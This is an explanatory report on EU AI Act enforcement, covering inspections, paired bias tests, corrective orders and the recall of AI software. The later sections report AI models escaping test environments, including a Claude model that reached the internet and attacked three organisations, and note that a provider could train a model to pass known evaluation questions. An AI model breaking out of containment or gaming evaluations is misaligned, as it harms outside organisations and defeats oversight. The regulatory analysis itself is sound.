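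The European Union's market surveillance rules let authorities inspect business premises unannounced, buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Each country decides whether its authority can use these powers directly or must first ask a court, so inspections may take longer to arrange in some countries than in others.

For software sold online, the undercover purchase may be the most useful of these powers. An official could open an account as an ordinary employer and run the paired test, with CVs that differ only in a career gap. Suppose the gap lowers the score by 4 points on average, and the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the official needs about

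(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 4² = 49 pairs.

The paired test requires far fewer cases than the 2,600 men and 2,600 women needed to compare the selection rates of real applicants. An authority could run the test in a day, but only if it already suspected career gaps were the problem.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority, and Article 75a spells out several of them:

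- It can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by formal decision, which it may not.
- During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal premises. If the company resists, national authorities must help, if necessary with the police.
- It can order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it.
- It can order a company to keep data and documents that the company might otherwise delete or overwrite.

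If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU. A developer whose engineers work in California can still receive a demand for documents or remote access, but AI Office officials have no right to enter its offices there.

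### Evaluating general-purpose models

The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model either if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, in which the member states are represented.

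Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, because the provider could otherwise read the test questions and train the model to pass them next time.

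These powers go well beyond what Article 74 expressly gives a national authority investigating a CV tool, but the AI Office does not intend to start with them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is quick and can teach officials what to ask for. But much of what the Office learns about a model's internal testing then comes from the company that did the testing, so the Office would need to run at least some of its own evaluations to know whether the answers are reliable.

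### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

People who complain to an authority about a breach have little control over what follows. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page shows that authorities handle complaints under their own procedures. EU data-protection law, by contrast, entitles complainants to learn the outcome and to go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, and may pass a misdirected complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents. Misdirected complaints seem likely because, as PPC Land noticed, the form's description of the Office's remit leaves out some of the exceptions in the law, including the one for systems that police forces and banks provide.

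Companies that build products on another company's model have their own channel for complaining to the Commission about the model's provider. The CV company could use it if it could not get the technical information it needs from its supplier. It would have to complain under its own name, and PPC Land points out that the supplier may gain access to the file. A small firm that depends on one supplier will probably hesitate to complain.

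Equality bodies can connect complaints from rejected applicants who each know very little on their own. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces the right to non-discrimination can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test. An equality body that received forty similar complaints about the same tool would have good reason to use these powers.

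A company's employees know the most about its incidents. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and any of them could have told a regulator. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. If an employer takes such action against someone who has reported a breach, it must prove that it had another reason. The authority that receives the report must normally give the whistleblower feedback within three months.

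The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). But legal protection for reports of AI Act breaches began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission acknowledged this gap, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The tool serves people connected to the providers the AI Office supervises, so an engineer at the CV company would have to use a national channel.

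Whistleblowers are especially valuable for events that happen before release. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face, as an outside company, could have raised the alarm itself. If the models had done the same damage inside OpenAI, outsiders could not have seen it.

Finally, the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Article 90*. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, and it allows but does not oblige the Commission to use its investigative powers.

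SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that an alert needs the votes of 31 of the panel's 60 members, a majority. Abstentions and unanswered e-mails have the same effect as votes against it, so if 45 members vote, 69% of them have to agree. This prevents a small minority from issuing an alert, but it could delay one when time is short. The panel can meet quickly when asked, as when the European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

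### Staff, budgets and missing authorities

In July 2026, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for the new powers over frontier models had 36 people. The whole AI Office had more than 125 in 2025, but many of them work on policy or promoting AI. The Omnibus has since added the supervision of AI systems in the largest online platforms to the Office's duties. It requires the Office to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

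The AI Act required member states to designate national authorities by 2 August 2025. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a consultant, reports that the Commission's list of 7 September 2026 still showed no authority in several member states and designations awaiting final approval in others. The AI Board met ten days later. Its agenda included enforcement priorities, recent incidents, cooperation on market surveillance and conformity assessment before release, which suggests that the countries that are ready have begun to plan casework.

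The lack of an authority in one country also affects people in other countries. If the CV company is based in a country without one, a French authority that needs the company's records has no counterpart there to ask for help. Even where a counterpart exists, it may refuse a request that would substantially impair its own work, and a small, overloaded authority could often truthfully give that reason.

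Postponing the high-risk rules gives countries until December 2027 to catch up on the systems in Annex III. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and the next reports are due in August 2027. Until then, nobody can reliably total the authorities' budgets across all 27 countries.

Staff numbers limit how many AI systems authorities can check. Suppose a country has five specialists who each work 200 days a year, and a thorough check of one system takes 30 working days. They can check about 33 systems a year. If the country's companies sell 1,000 high-risk systems, the specialists can check each one about once every 30 years, by which time the company will have replaced it many times. Authorities therefore depend on complaints, whistleblowers and incident reports to decide which systems to check.

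### What inspections of ordinary products show

Authorities have inspected toys, electrical goods and building materials for decades, and many fail inspection. When the Commission proposed the current market surveillance rules in 2017, it reported failure rates of 32% for toys, 40% for personal protective equipment, 47% for construction products and 58% for electronics.

The number of inspections across the EU is harder to establish because countries have counted them differently. In Germany, a 2011 law set a guideline of one sample a year for every 2,000 inhabitants, or about 40,000 nationwide, which is a tiny share of the products on sale.

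The failure rates do not mean that a third of all toys are unsafe. The figures include breaches of rules on consumer information, so a missing address on a label may count as a failure. More importantly, authorities choose what to inspect by risk. Suppose 10% of products come from makers with a bad record and half of those products fail, compared with 4% of all others. The true failure rate is then

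0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 8.6%.

If the authority devotes 80% of its checks to the makers with a bad record, it will record a failure rate of

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.04 ≈ 41%.

Targeting inspections helps an authority find more bad products, but it makes the resulting figures a poor measure of the market as a whole. An increase from one year to the next may only mean that the authority has become better at choosing targets. The figures can also be too low, because an inspector who checks only the paperwork will miss a dangerous fault in a product with perfect documents.

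AI authorities could avoid this problem more easily than toy inspectors can, because providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database from which authorities could draw a random sample. If they checked 100 systems at random and 20 failed, the true failure rate among registered systems would probably be between about 12% and 28%. Random checks would show how well self-certification works far better than any number of checks prompted by complaints, although they would miss companies that never registered.

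### Can authorities test what they do not understand?

Sceptics object that these powers are of little use to an authority that lacks the expertise to interpret what it receives. An authority may obtain a terabyte of training data, for example, and have nobody who knows what to look for. The provider built the system, knows its weak points and can pay engineers several times a civil servant's salary.

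The Volkswagen scandal suggests that this objection is too broad. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators in Europe and the United States had approved the cars without noticing. In 2014 a small team at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and found that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The team did not need to understand the software to discover this. American regulators then pressed the company for an explanation until it confessed in September 2015.

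The same approach works for the CV tool, where 49 pairs of CVs can reveal a bias that nobody could find by reading the model's weights. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of purposes and which may fail only after a long series of unusual steps. Authorities also have no fixed limit to compare the results with. The objection is a serious one for these models, and authorities need people who know how to provoke dangerous behaviour.

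The AI Office can appoint outside experts for its investigations, and national authorities can call on the scientific panel for a fee. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Because the authority chooses and pays these experts, the arrangement resembles the reformed audits in Gujarat, which produced much more truthful results than audits that the factories paid for.

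Finding enough independent experts is difficult because many people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for the few companies that build one. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban on experts with these contracts would exclude many who are qualified, so publishing experts' interests may be a more practical safeguard.

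Another reply is to make companies pay. Countries may let their authorities reclaim the full cost of their work on cases of non-compliance, and the AI Office can reclaim its costs too, including staff time. However, this covers only checks that find a breach. If a check costs €50,000 and 30% of checks find a breach, the authority recovers an average of €15,000 per check and must fund the other €35,000 itself. It also has a financial reason to pursue obvious offenders instead of sampling at random, and doing so would make its failure rates even less representative.

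Authorities can also pool their testing. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one EU testing facility for AI, which would test systems for national authorities and develop new methods. The Act sets no deadline for this. The 2019 rules on ordinary products provided for similar facilities, but the Commission did not adopt the procedure for designating them until 2022.

Pooling can begin before there is a central laboratory. Under the market surveillance rules, an authority can use evidence from another country without further formalities. If the Dutch authority ran the paired test on the CV tool and documented it well, the other 26 countries could rely on the result. A country with only two specialists could then have them examine tools that nobody else had examined.

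## Corrective orders

A corrective order is a binding instruction from an authority to repair an AI system, restrict its use or take it off the market. The authority needs a legal ground for the order, even when a paired test has shown that a CV-screening tool marks people down for career gaps, and it must give the company a chance to be heard. A ban in one country extends to the rest of the EU only if no other country objects or the Commission finds the ban justified.

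### Three grounds for an order

Most orders will probably be based on a breach of the Act's requirements, which Article 79 covers. For example, the CV company may never have examined its training data for bias, which Article 10 requires it to do.

A system can also meet every requirement and still do harm. Suppose a harmonised standard allows a gap of up to four percentage points between the shares of male and female applicants that a hiring tool puts forward. The CV tool, which puts forward 20% of men and 17% of women, meets that standard but turns away thousands of women across 300 employers. *Article 82*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authority to consult the public body that protects the right concerned and then to make the company remove the risk. A company therefore can't avoid an order just by showing that it followed the standard.

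The remaining ground is a formal defect, for which the authority does not have to show that anyone is at risk. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists a missing or misused CE mark, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing entry in the EU database, the lack of an authorised representative where the law requires one, and unavailable technical documentation.

| Ground | What the authority must establish | Time to correct | Review at EU level |
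|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a requirement (Article 79) | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | At most 15 working days | Other countries have three months to object to a national ban |
| Risk despite compliance (Article 82) | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | A period the authority may set | The Commission reviews every case, with no deadline |
| Formal defect (Article 83) | A mark, document, registration or representative is missing or wrong | A period the authority may set | None specified |

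Formal defects are the easiest to prove. An official can check in minutes whether a CV-screening tool is in the EU database, while proving a substantive breach may take weeks of testing. If the defect persists, the authority can restrict the tool or have it withdrawn or recalled, as long as the measure is proportionate. But the company can end the matter by filing the missing paperwork, without fixing any bias in the tool.

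### The provider's own duty to correct

The provider should act before any authority orders it to. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider must take corrective action immediately if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system breaks the Act. If a CV-screening tool's monthly figures show women faring worse than men because nobody checked the training data, the provider can't wait for its lawyers to agree that this is a breach. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the employers that use the tool.

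The provider chooses the remedy and does not need approval for it. If the CV company needs six weeks to train a fairer model, Article 20 does not specify whether the faulty version may keep running in the meantime. Since the provider must act immediately, the better reading is that the company must at least switch off the part that penalises career gaps.

This duty to correct applies only to breaches. In the example of the four-point standard, the tool breaks no requirement, so Article 20 does not oblige the company to change it. The company still has to investigate and report a known risk, but only an order under Article 82 can force it to do more.

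### From first complaint to EU-wide effect

The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the national procedure, and the table applies it to the CV tool. In this hypothetical case, a German company launched the tool after December 2027, so the exemption for older systems does not apply, and a French authority takes up the case. The Act sets some of the time limits, and the other dates are assumptions.

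| Date | Step | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | A rejected applicant complains to the French authority | None |
| 24 January | After a paired test, the authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk and starts an evaluation | None |
| 6 March | The authority finds a breach and asks the company for its response | Normally at least 10 working days to respond |
| 21 March | The authority orders the company to correct the tool | "Without undue delay" after the finding |
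| 11 April | The deadline passes and the company has only reworded its instructions | At most 15 working days |
| 12 April | The authority provisionally bans the tool in France and notifies the Commission and the other countries | "Without undue delay" |
| 12 July | Nobody has objected, so the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the tool too | Three months from the notification |
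| 12 October | If there was an objection, the Commission must have decided by now | Six months from the notification |

The tool wrongly screens out about 3,000 people a month, so about 9,000 lose a fair chance between the complaint and the April deadline. If the company obeys the order, the harm then ends across the EU, because the company must correct every copy it has supplied on the EU market.

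If it refuses, the ban at first protects only applicants in France. Only a fifth of the 300 employers are there, so the tool still wrongs 2,400 people a month elsewhere. The total number of people wronged since the complaint reaches 16,200 by 12 July, and 23,400 by 12 October if another country objects.

Only the Commission and other national authorities can trigger the review. The company can defend itself before the French authority and in the French courts, but to stop the ban from spreading it would have to persuade an authority to object, most likely the one in its home country. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, the Commission then consults the French authority and the company, evaluates the ban and decides whether it is justified. If so, every country must restrict the tool. If not, France must lift its ban, which can remain in place until then.

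Silence counts as agreement under this procedure. That saves a lot of time, since 26 authorities would seldom all reply, but it also means a ban can take effect across the EU without anyone outside France having looked at the evidence. The other countries can act earlier on the French test results.

For AI practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

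The largest uncertainty is the length of the evaluation, for which the law sets no deadline. The timeline allows 30 working days, as in the earlier estimate of what authorities can check. If the authority has a queue of older cases and needs six months longer, another 18,000 people lose out before the company receives an order. Saving a few weeks on the later steps would make little difference by comparison.

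The EU's market surveillance rules provide a faster route for serious risks. Authorities must have a product that poses a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk, and they skip the 10-day hearing if the case is urgent. An authority could use this route for an emergency-call system that leaves heart attack patients waiting. For a hiring tool, it would have to argue that discrimination alone can be a serious and urgent risk.

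### How the AI Office orders changes to a system

If a model developer sells a CV screener built on its own model, the AI Office handles the case. The European Union added a separate procedure for this in the Omnibus, in Articles 75a to 75d:

1. The AI Office opens an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and notifies the company.
2. The company may offer commitments. If the AI Office finds them sufficient, it can make them binding and close the case.
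3. Otherwise, it sends the company preliminary findings, which explain the suspected breach and the measures it is considering.
4. The company may inspect the file, apart from confidential and internal documents, and defend itself.
5. The AI Office adopts a decision that establishes the breach, orders the company to correct it within a reasonable period, and may impose a fine.
6. It publishes the decision, with the company's name and any penalty.

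The AI Office must notify each country's authority before it bans, withdraws or recalls a system there, but that authority has no right to object. A decision can therefore take effect in all 27 countries at once, without the three to six months that a contested French ban would need. However, Article 75c sets no deadline for the investigation and replaces the 15 working days with a "reasonable period". Articles 75b to 75d do not expressly provide for a temporary ban during the investigation, although the AI Office also has the general powers of a national authority.

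Commitments could be much quicker than a full decision. The developer might promise to ignore career gaps from next week and to run the paired test every month. The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the developer breaks its promise, or if it gave incomplete or misleading information. But a case that ends in commitments contains no finding of a breach that rejected applicants could rely on in court. A promise to "improve fairness" would be nearly useless, since nobody could tell whether the developer had broken it.

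The Commission has also drafted detailed rules on access to the file and on limitation periods. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection would matter to an employer that hands over test results about its software supplier.

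### How the Commission orders changes to a model

General-purpose models have their own procedure. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that, where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative
- reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation of the model has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk at EU level
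- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The word "request" sounds voluntary, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission recall a model without a formal evaluation, even though it needs the results of one before it can ask for better safeguards. The courts would probably not accept such a recall, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and a recall is hard to defend if nobody has evaluated whether a milder step would be enough.

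Under Article 93, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, and the Commission may then make the provider's commitments binding. Unlike Article 75b, which covers AI systems, Article 93 has no rule on when the Commission can reopen a case it closed this way.

### The first test: agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

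The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Most went to companies that had no informal contact with the Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a model from each of these two companies.

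On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about further incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that providers had to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned this power publicly in connection with particular incidents.

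The inquiry became more specific in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. The requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, the Commission asked whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of.

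On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. On 6 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Stanciuc reported that the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or requested any measure, and was not publicly known to have evaluated the models under Article 92.

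Doubt about whether the Act applies may explain part of the delay. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers disagree.

The dispute depends largely on whether the models were already on the market. If customers could already use a model when it escaped, the exemption does not apply, because it covers only activity before release. If the model was still unreleased, the Commission could rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies could answer that these duties apply to providers, and that a developer becomes a provider only by releasing the model.

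The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that exception probably doesn't help the Commission much. The Act uses the term for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and these agents were not supposed to leave it.

The most defensible option seems to be a middle course in which the Commission treats the escapes as evidence about the companies' general safety practices and asks whether those practices are good enough for the models they sell in the EU. This would not require the Commission to regulate research as such, but it would still leave a gap for a company that tests a dangerous model and never releases it.

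It is also unclear what an order would achieve. Withdrawing a model from European customers would not prevent the next escape from a test environment in California. An order to reduce the risk, for example by isolating test environments better, would address the cause, but such an order requires an evaluation and a serious concern about systemic risk at EU level. This may be why the Commission asked whether the agents had entered the systems of any organisation based in the EU. The threat of withdrawal could still put pressure on the companies, because neither would want to lose the European market over a safeguard it could afford.

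### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data-protection authorities have moved much faster. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages.

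OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, set out what the company would have to change. The service returned on 28 April with clearer information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. The Garante did not announce the outcome of its investigation until December 2024.

In January 2025 the Garante acted even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January it asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected and where the data went. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

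European data-protection law lets an authority restrict the use of personal data while it is still investigating, but under Article 79 of the AI Act the authority normally has to finish its evaluation, find a breach and wait for the company to miss a deadline before it can ban anything. The Garante also did not need to wait for another country, because neither company had an EU establishment that would have made a different authority responsible.

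The kind of fault also mattered. The Garante could see from outside that ChatGPT had no age check and inadequate privacy information. These faults resemble the formal defects in Article 83 more than a bias that only a test can reveal, so the two orders do not show that an authority could have stopped the CV tool within ten days of hearing about it. They do suggest that an authority can use a company's refusal to answer. If the CV company had no technical documentation to hand over, the French authority could act on that alone under Article 83, after giving the company time to produce the documentation.

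Acting quickly also had drawbacks. People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, although authorities in other countries let the service continue with the same faults. The order led to quick fixes only for the simpler faults. Regulators took far longer to examine whether OpenAI could lawfully train a model on personal data from the internet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows the opposite danger. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Within days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft, told airlines how pilots should respond if this happened again, while Boeing worked on new software.

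Within weeks, an internal FAA analysis forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. The analysis assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to the congressional committee that later published it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was finished, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

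China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the EU did so on 12 March. That evening, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding them. It grounded them on 13 March, citing new evidence of similarities between the two crashes. The US grounding lasted until November 2020.

The forecast looks damning in hindsight, but it is possible to see why officials thought they could wait. Fifteen crashes over 45 years, the upper estimate of the fleet's life, is one every three years. Over a wait of five months, that makes

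5 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.14 crashes,

or about 20 deaths if a crash kills 150 people. The fleet was then less than a tenth of the size that Boeing expected it to reach, which made the near-term estimate lower still.

The whole case for waiting depended on the assumption that pilots would cope in time, and this was its weakness. The first crash had happened after only 17 months of service, when few of the aircraft were flying. The FAA could reply that the Lion Air crew had not known about the software and later crews would, but nobody had tested whether ordinary crews would cope. An authority would face a similar problem if the provider of an emergency-call system promised a repair in three months and said that dispatchers would catch the errors until then.

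The FAA also knew far more than an AI authority usually will. It had data from the first aircraft's flight recorder, and it knew the cause and how many aircraft were in service. But it had no rule, set in advance, for how high the forecast risk had to be to ground the fleet, so better information alone would not have been enough.

### What evidence should be enough

The evidence an authority needs should depend on what the order costs and what the delay costs. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm it does each month if it is, and *C* the monthly cost of the order. A temporary order is worth making while the authority investigates if

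*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

Suppose each wrongful rejection by the CV tool does €500 of harm. At 3,000 wrongful rejections a month, *H* is €1.5 million. If switching off the whole tool costs the employers €600,000 a month in extra work, the authority should order this only if the fault is at least 40% likely. If it orders the company to stop using career gaps, at a cost of €60,000 a month, a 4% likelihood is enough.

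A good test can provide that much evidence quickly. Say one tool in ten has this fault. The paired test with 49 pairs detects the fault 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so after one positive result the probability that the fault is real is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

A second positive result with a fresh set of CVs raises it to about 97%. After one positive result, the authority could justify a temporary stop, and after two it would have strong evidence for a lasting order.

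Orders against useful safety systems need more care, because switching the system off can also kill. Suppose that, compared with a sound emergency-call system, a faulty one leads to ten more deaths a month and dispatchers working alone to four more. The authority should then order the system switched off only if a fault is more than 40% likely. If dispatchers can ignore the system's ranking for possible heart attacks and still use it for all other calls, an order to do that would cause fewer deaths than a shutdown, so much weaker evidence would justify it.

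The main argument against acting on such probabilities is that authorities would make more mistakes, which would harm companies. A small provider might lose its customers during a two-month suspension and not get them back after the authority clears it. This risk is a good reason to keep early orders narrow and short, to let the company challenge them quickly, and to require the authority to repeat its test before extending them. It is a weaker reason to wait, because the rejected applicants are harmed if the authority waits when it should have acted, and they are less able than the company to prove what they lost.

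Article 79 fits this approach only in part. It lets an authority start an evaluation on reasonable suspicion, but outside urgent cases it provides no mild temporary order for the period before a breach is found. Authorities could partly fill this gap by publishing in advance what evidence they will treat as enough to find a breach, such as a difference in scores that appears in two separate paired tests. A provider that sees the same result in its own monitoring would then have reason to consider its tool in breach, and would have to correct it under Article 20 without waiting for an order.

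## Withdrawal, recall and repair of AI software

An order to correct a CV-screening tool protects nobody until somebody changes the software that employers use. How long that takes depends mainly on where the software runs. A company can replace a system on its own servers within hours, but it can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What the terms mean

In the amended AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market (Article 3(17)). A recall aims to have systems that deployers already use sent back to the provider, taken out of service or disabled (Article 3(16)). The CV company withdraws its tool if it stops signing up new employers, and recalls it if it also switches the tool off for the 300 employers that use it.

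Disabling is therefore one form of recall, although Article 20 lists it separately. The Act does not define repair. This section uses the word to mean changing a system to remove a fault while people go on using it, which the Act calls bringing the system into conformity.

American regulators use "recall" more broadly than the AI Act does. When Tesla sent a software update to two million cars in 2023, it counted as a recall under US law, though nobody returned a car and the software stayed in use. In the Act's terms, the update was a repair. Most American "recalls" of software are repairs in this sense, which matters when comparing recall figures.

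The European definitions leave two gaps. They cover AI systems but not models, although Article 93 lets the Commission request the recall of a general-purpose model. A developer could dispute whether such a recall includes copies inside other firms' products. The definition of recall also mentions only deployers, and someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer. For a system sold only to consumers, an authority would probably have to rely on the EU's general market surveillance rules, which define recall in terms of end users.

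Neither withdrawal nor recall covers decisions that the system has already made. The company could recall the CV tool without anyone reviewing the applicants the tool wrongly rejected. It would be more useful to rescore their CVs and send employers the names of those who should have been shortlisted, at least where the jobs are still open and the records still exist.

### Why the form of release matters

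| Form of release | Repair | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted system, such as the CV tool | Replace the version on the servers | Refuse new customers | Switch off existing accounts |
| Software in a device, such as a scanner | Send an update or a technician | Stop shipping the device | Disable the function or take the device out of use |
| Model inside other firms' products | Change the model behind the interface | Refuse access to new firms | Cut off firms that already use it |
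| Downloaded model weights | Publish a better version and hope users switch | Remove the download page | Ask users to delete their copies |

Hosted systems are easy to change because customers never hold a copy of the software. An employer using a hosted CV-screening tool, for example, sends CVs to the provider's servers, and the provider decides which version scores them. A careful provider first sends perhaps 1% of the CVs to the repaired version, compares the results and then moves the rest. If the new version has problems, engineers can switch back to the old one, as long as they kept it. Switching versions is quick, but finding the cause of a bias, training a fairer model and testing it can take weeks.

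Software in a device takes longer to update because the new version has to reach every unit. Some medical scanners are offline, and a hospital may want its own technicians to test the new version before a radiologist relies on it.

A developer that changes a model built into other firms' products changes all those products at once, including ones that worked well. Suppose the CV company uses a language model to summarise work experience and has tuned its instructions to how that model responds. The developer repairs an unrelated security flaw, and the new version starts to leave out part-time jobs. The CV company has to detect and correct this, and the change could count as a substantial modification, depending on what the company planned for.

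Once a developer releases weights for download, it loses control of them. A user can run the file on a computer with no internet connection, copy it, or train it further and publish the result under another name. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Even if 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% delete it on request, 100 people still have it, and any of them can post it again.

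Authorities still have some power over what people build with such weights. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to high-risk ones. If the CV company built its tool on downloaded weights, it is the tool's provider and must correct it as any other provider would. An authority can therefore enforce the rules against identifiable businesses, but it is unlikely to be able to do so against an anonymous user who wants the model because its developer withdrew it.

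AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, complicate withdrawal even when the system is hosted. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. Switching off the model behind an agent prevents it from taking further steps, but does not cancel orders it has already placed or stop a program it started on someone else's server.

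### Who pays when a model disappears

If the CV tool goes offline, the 300 employers that use it will have to read 300,000 applications a month themselves. At four minutes per application and €30 an hour, this costs them €600,000 a month, the figure assumed earlier. The tool's provider loses its subscription income, but the AI Act does not require it to compensate the employers.

Other EU laws fill little of this gap. The new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data, so it does not cover an employer's extra staff costs. Compensation for those costs therefore usually depends on the contract, and standard contracts tend to let the supplier retire a model and cap its liability. A large bank may negotiate better terms than a firm with ten employees.

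Withdrawing a model does wider harm when many products depend on it, since firms that had no part in the fault lose a component and their customers lose the product. Private users can also object strongly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many complained that it restored the old model for paying users within days. An authority that considers recalling a popular model will face the same complaints, along with warnings from hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Some of those warnings will be justified. Firms can reduce the damage by testing a second model before they need it. Keeping downloaded weights protects them from losing access altogether, but it also makes those weights impossible to recall.

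### How many products a recall reaches

Recalls of ordinary goods often fail because owners don't respond. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 2017 that companies corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected products were unsold goods in warehouses and shops. Owners may never hear of a recall, or may decide that returning a cheap product isn't worth the trouble.

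Repair rates are higher for recalled cars because the authorities register their owners. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had, on average, only about 65% of recalled vehicles repaired within the 18 months that carmakers report on.

Software updates can nearly eliminate this problem. Tesla's own recalls allow a comparison within one company.

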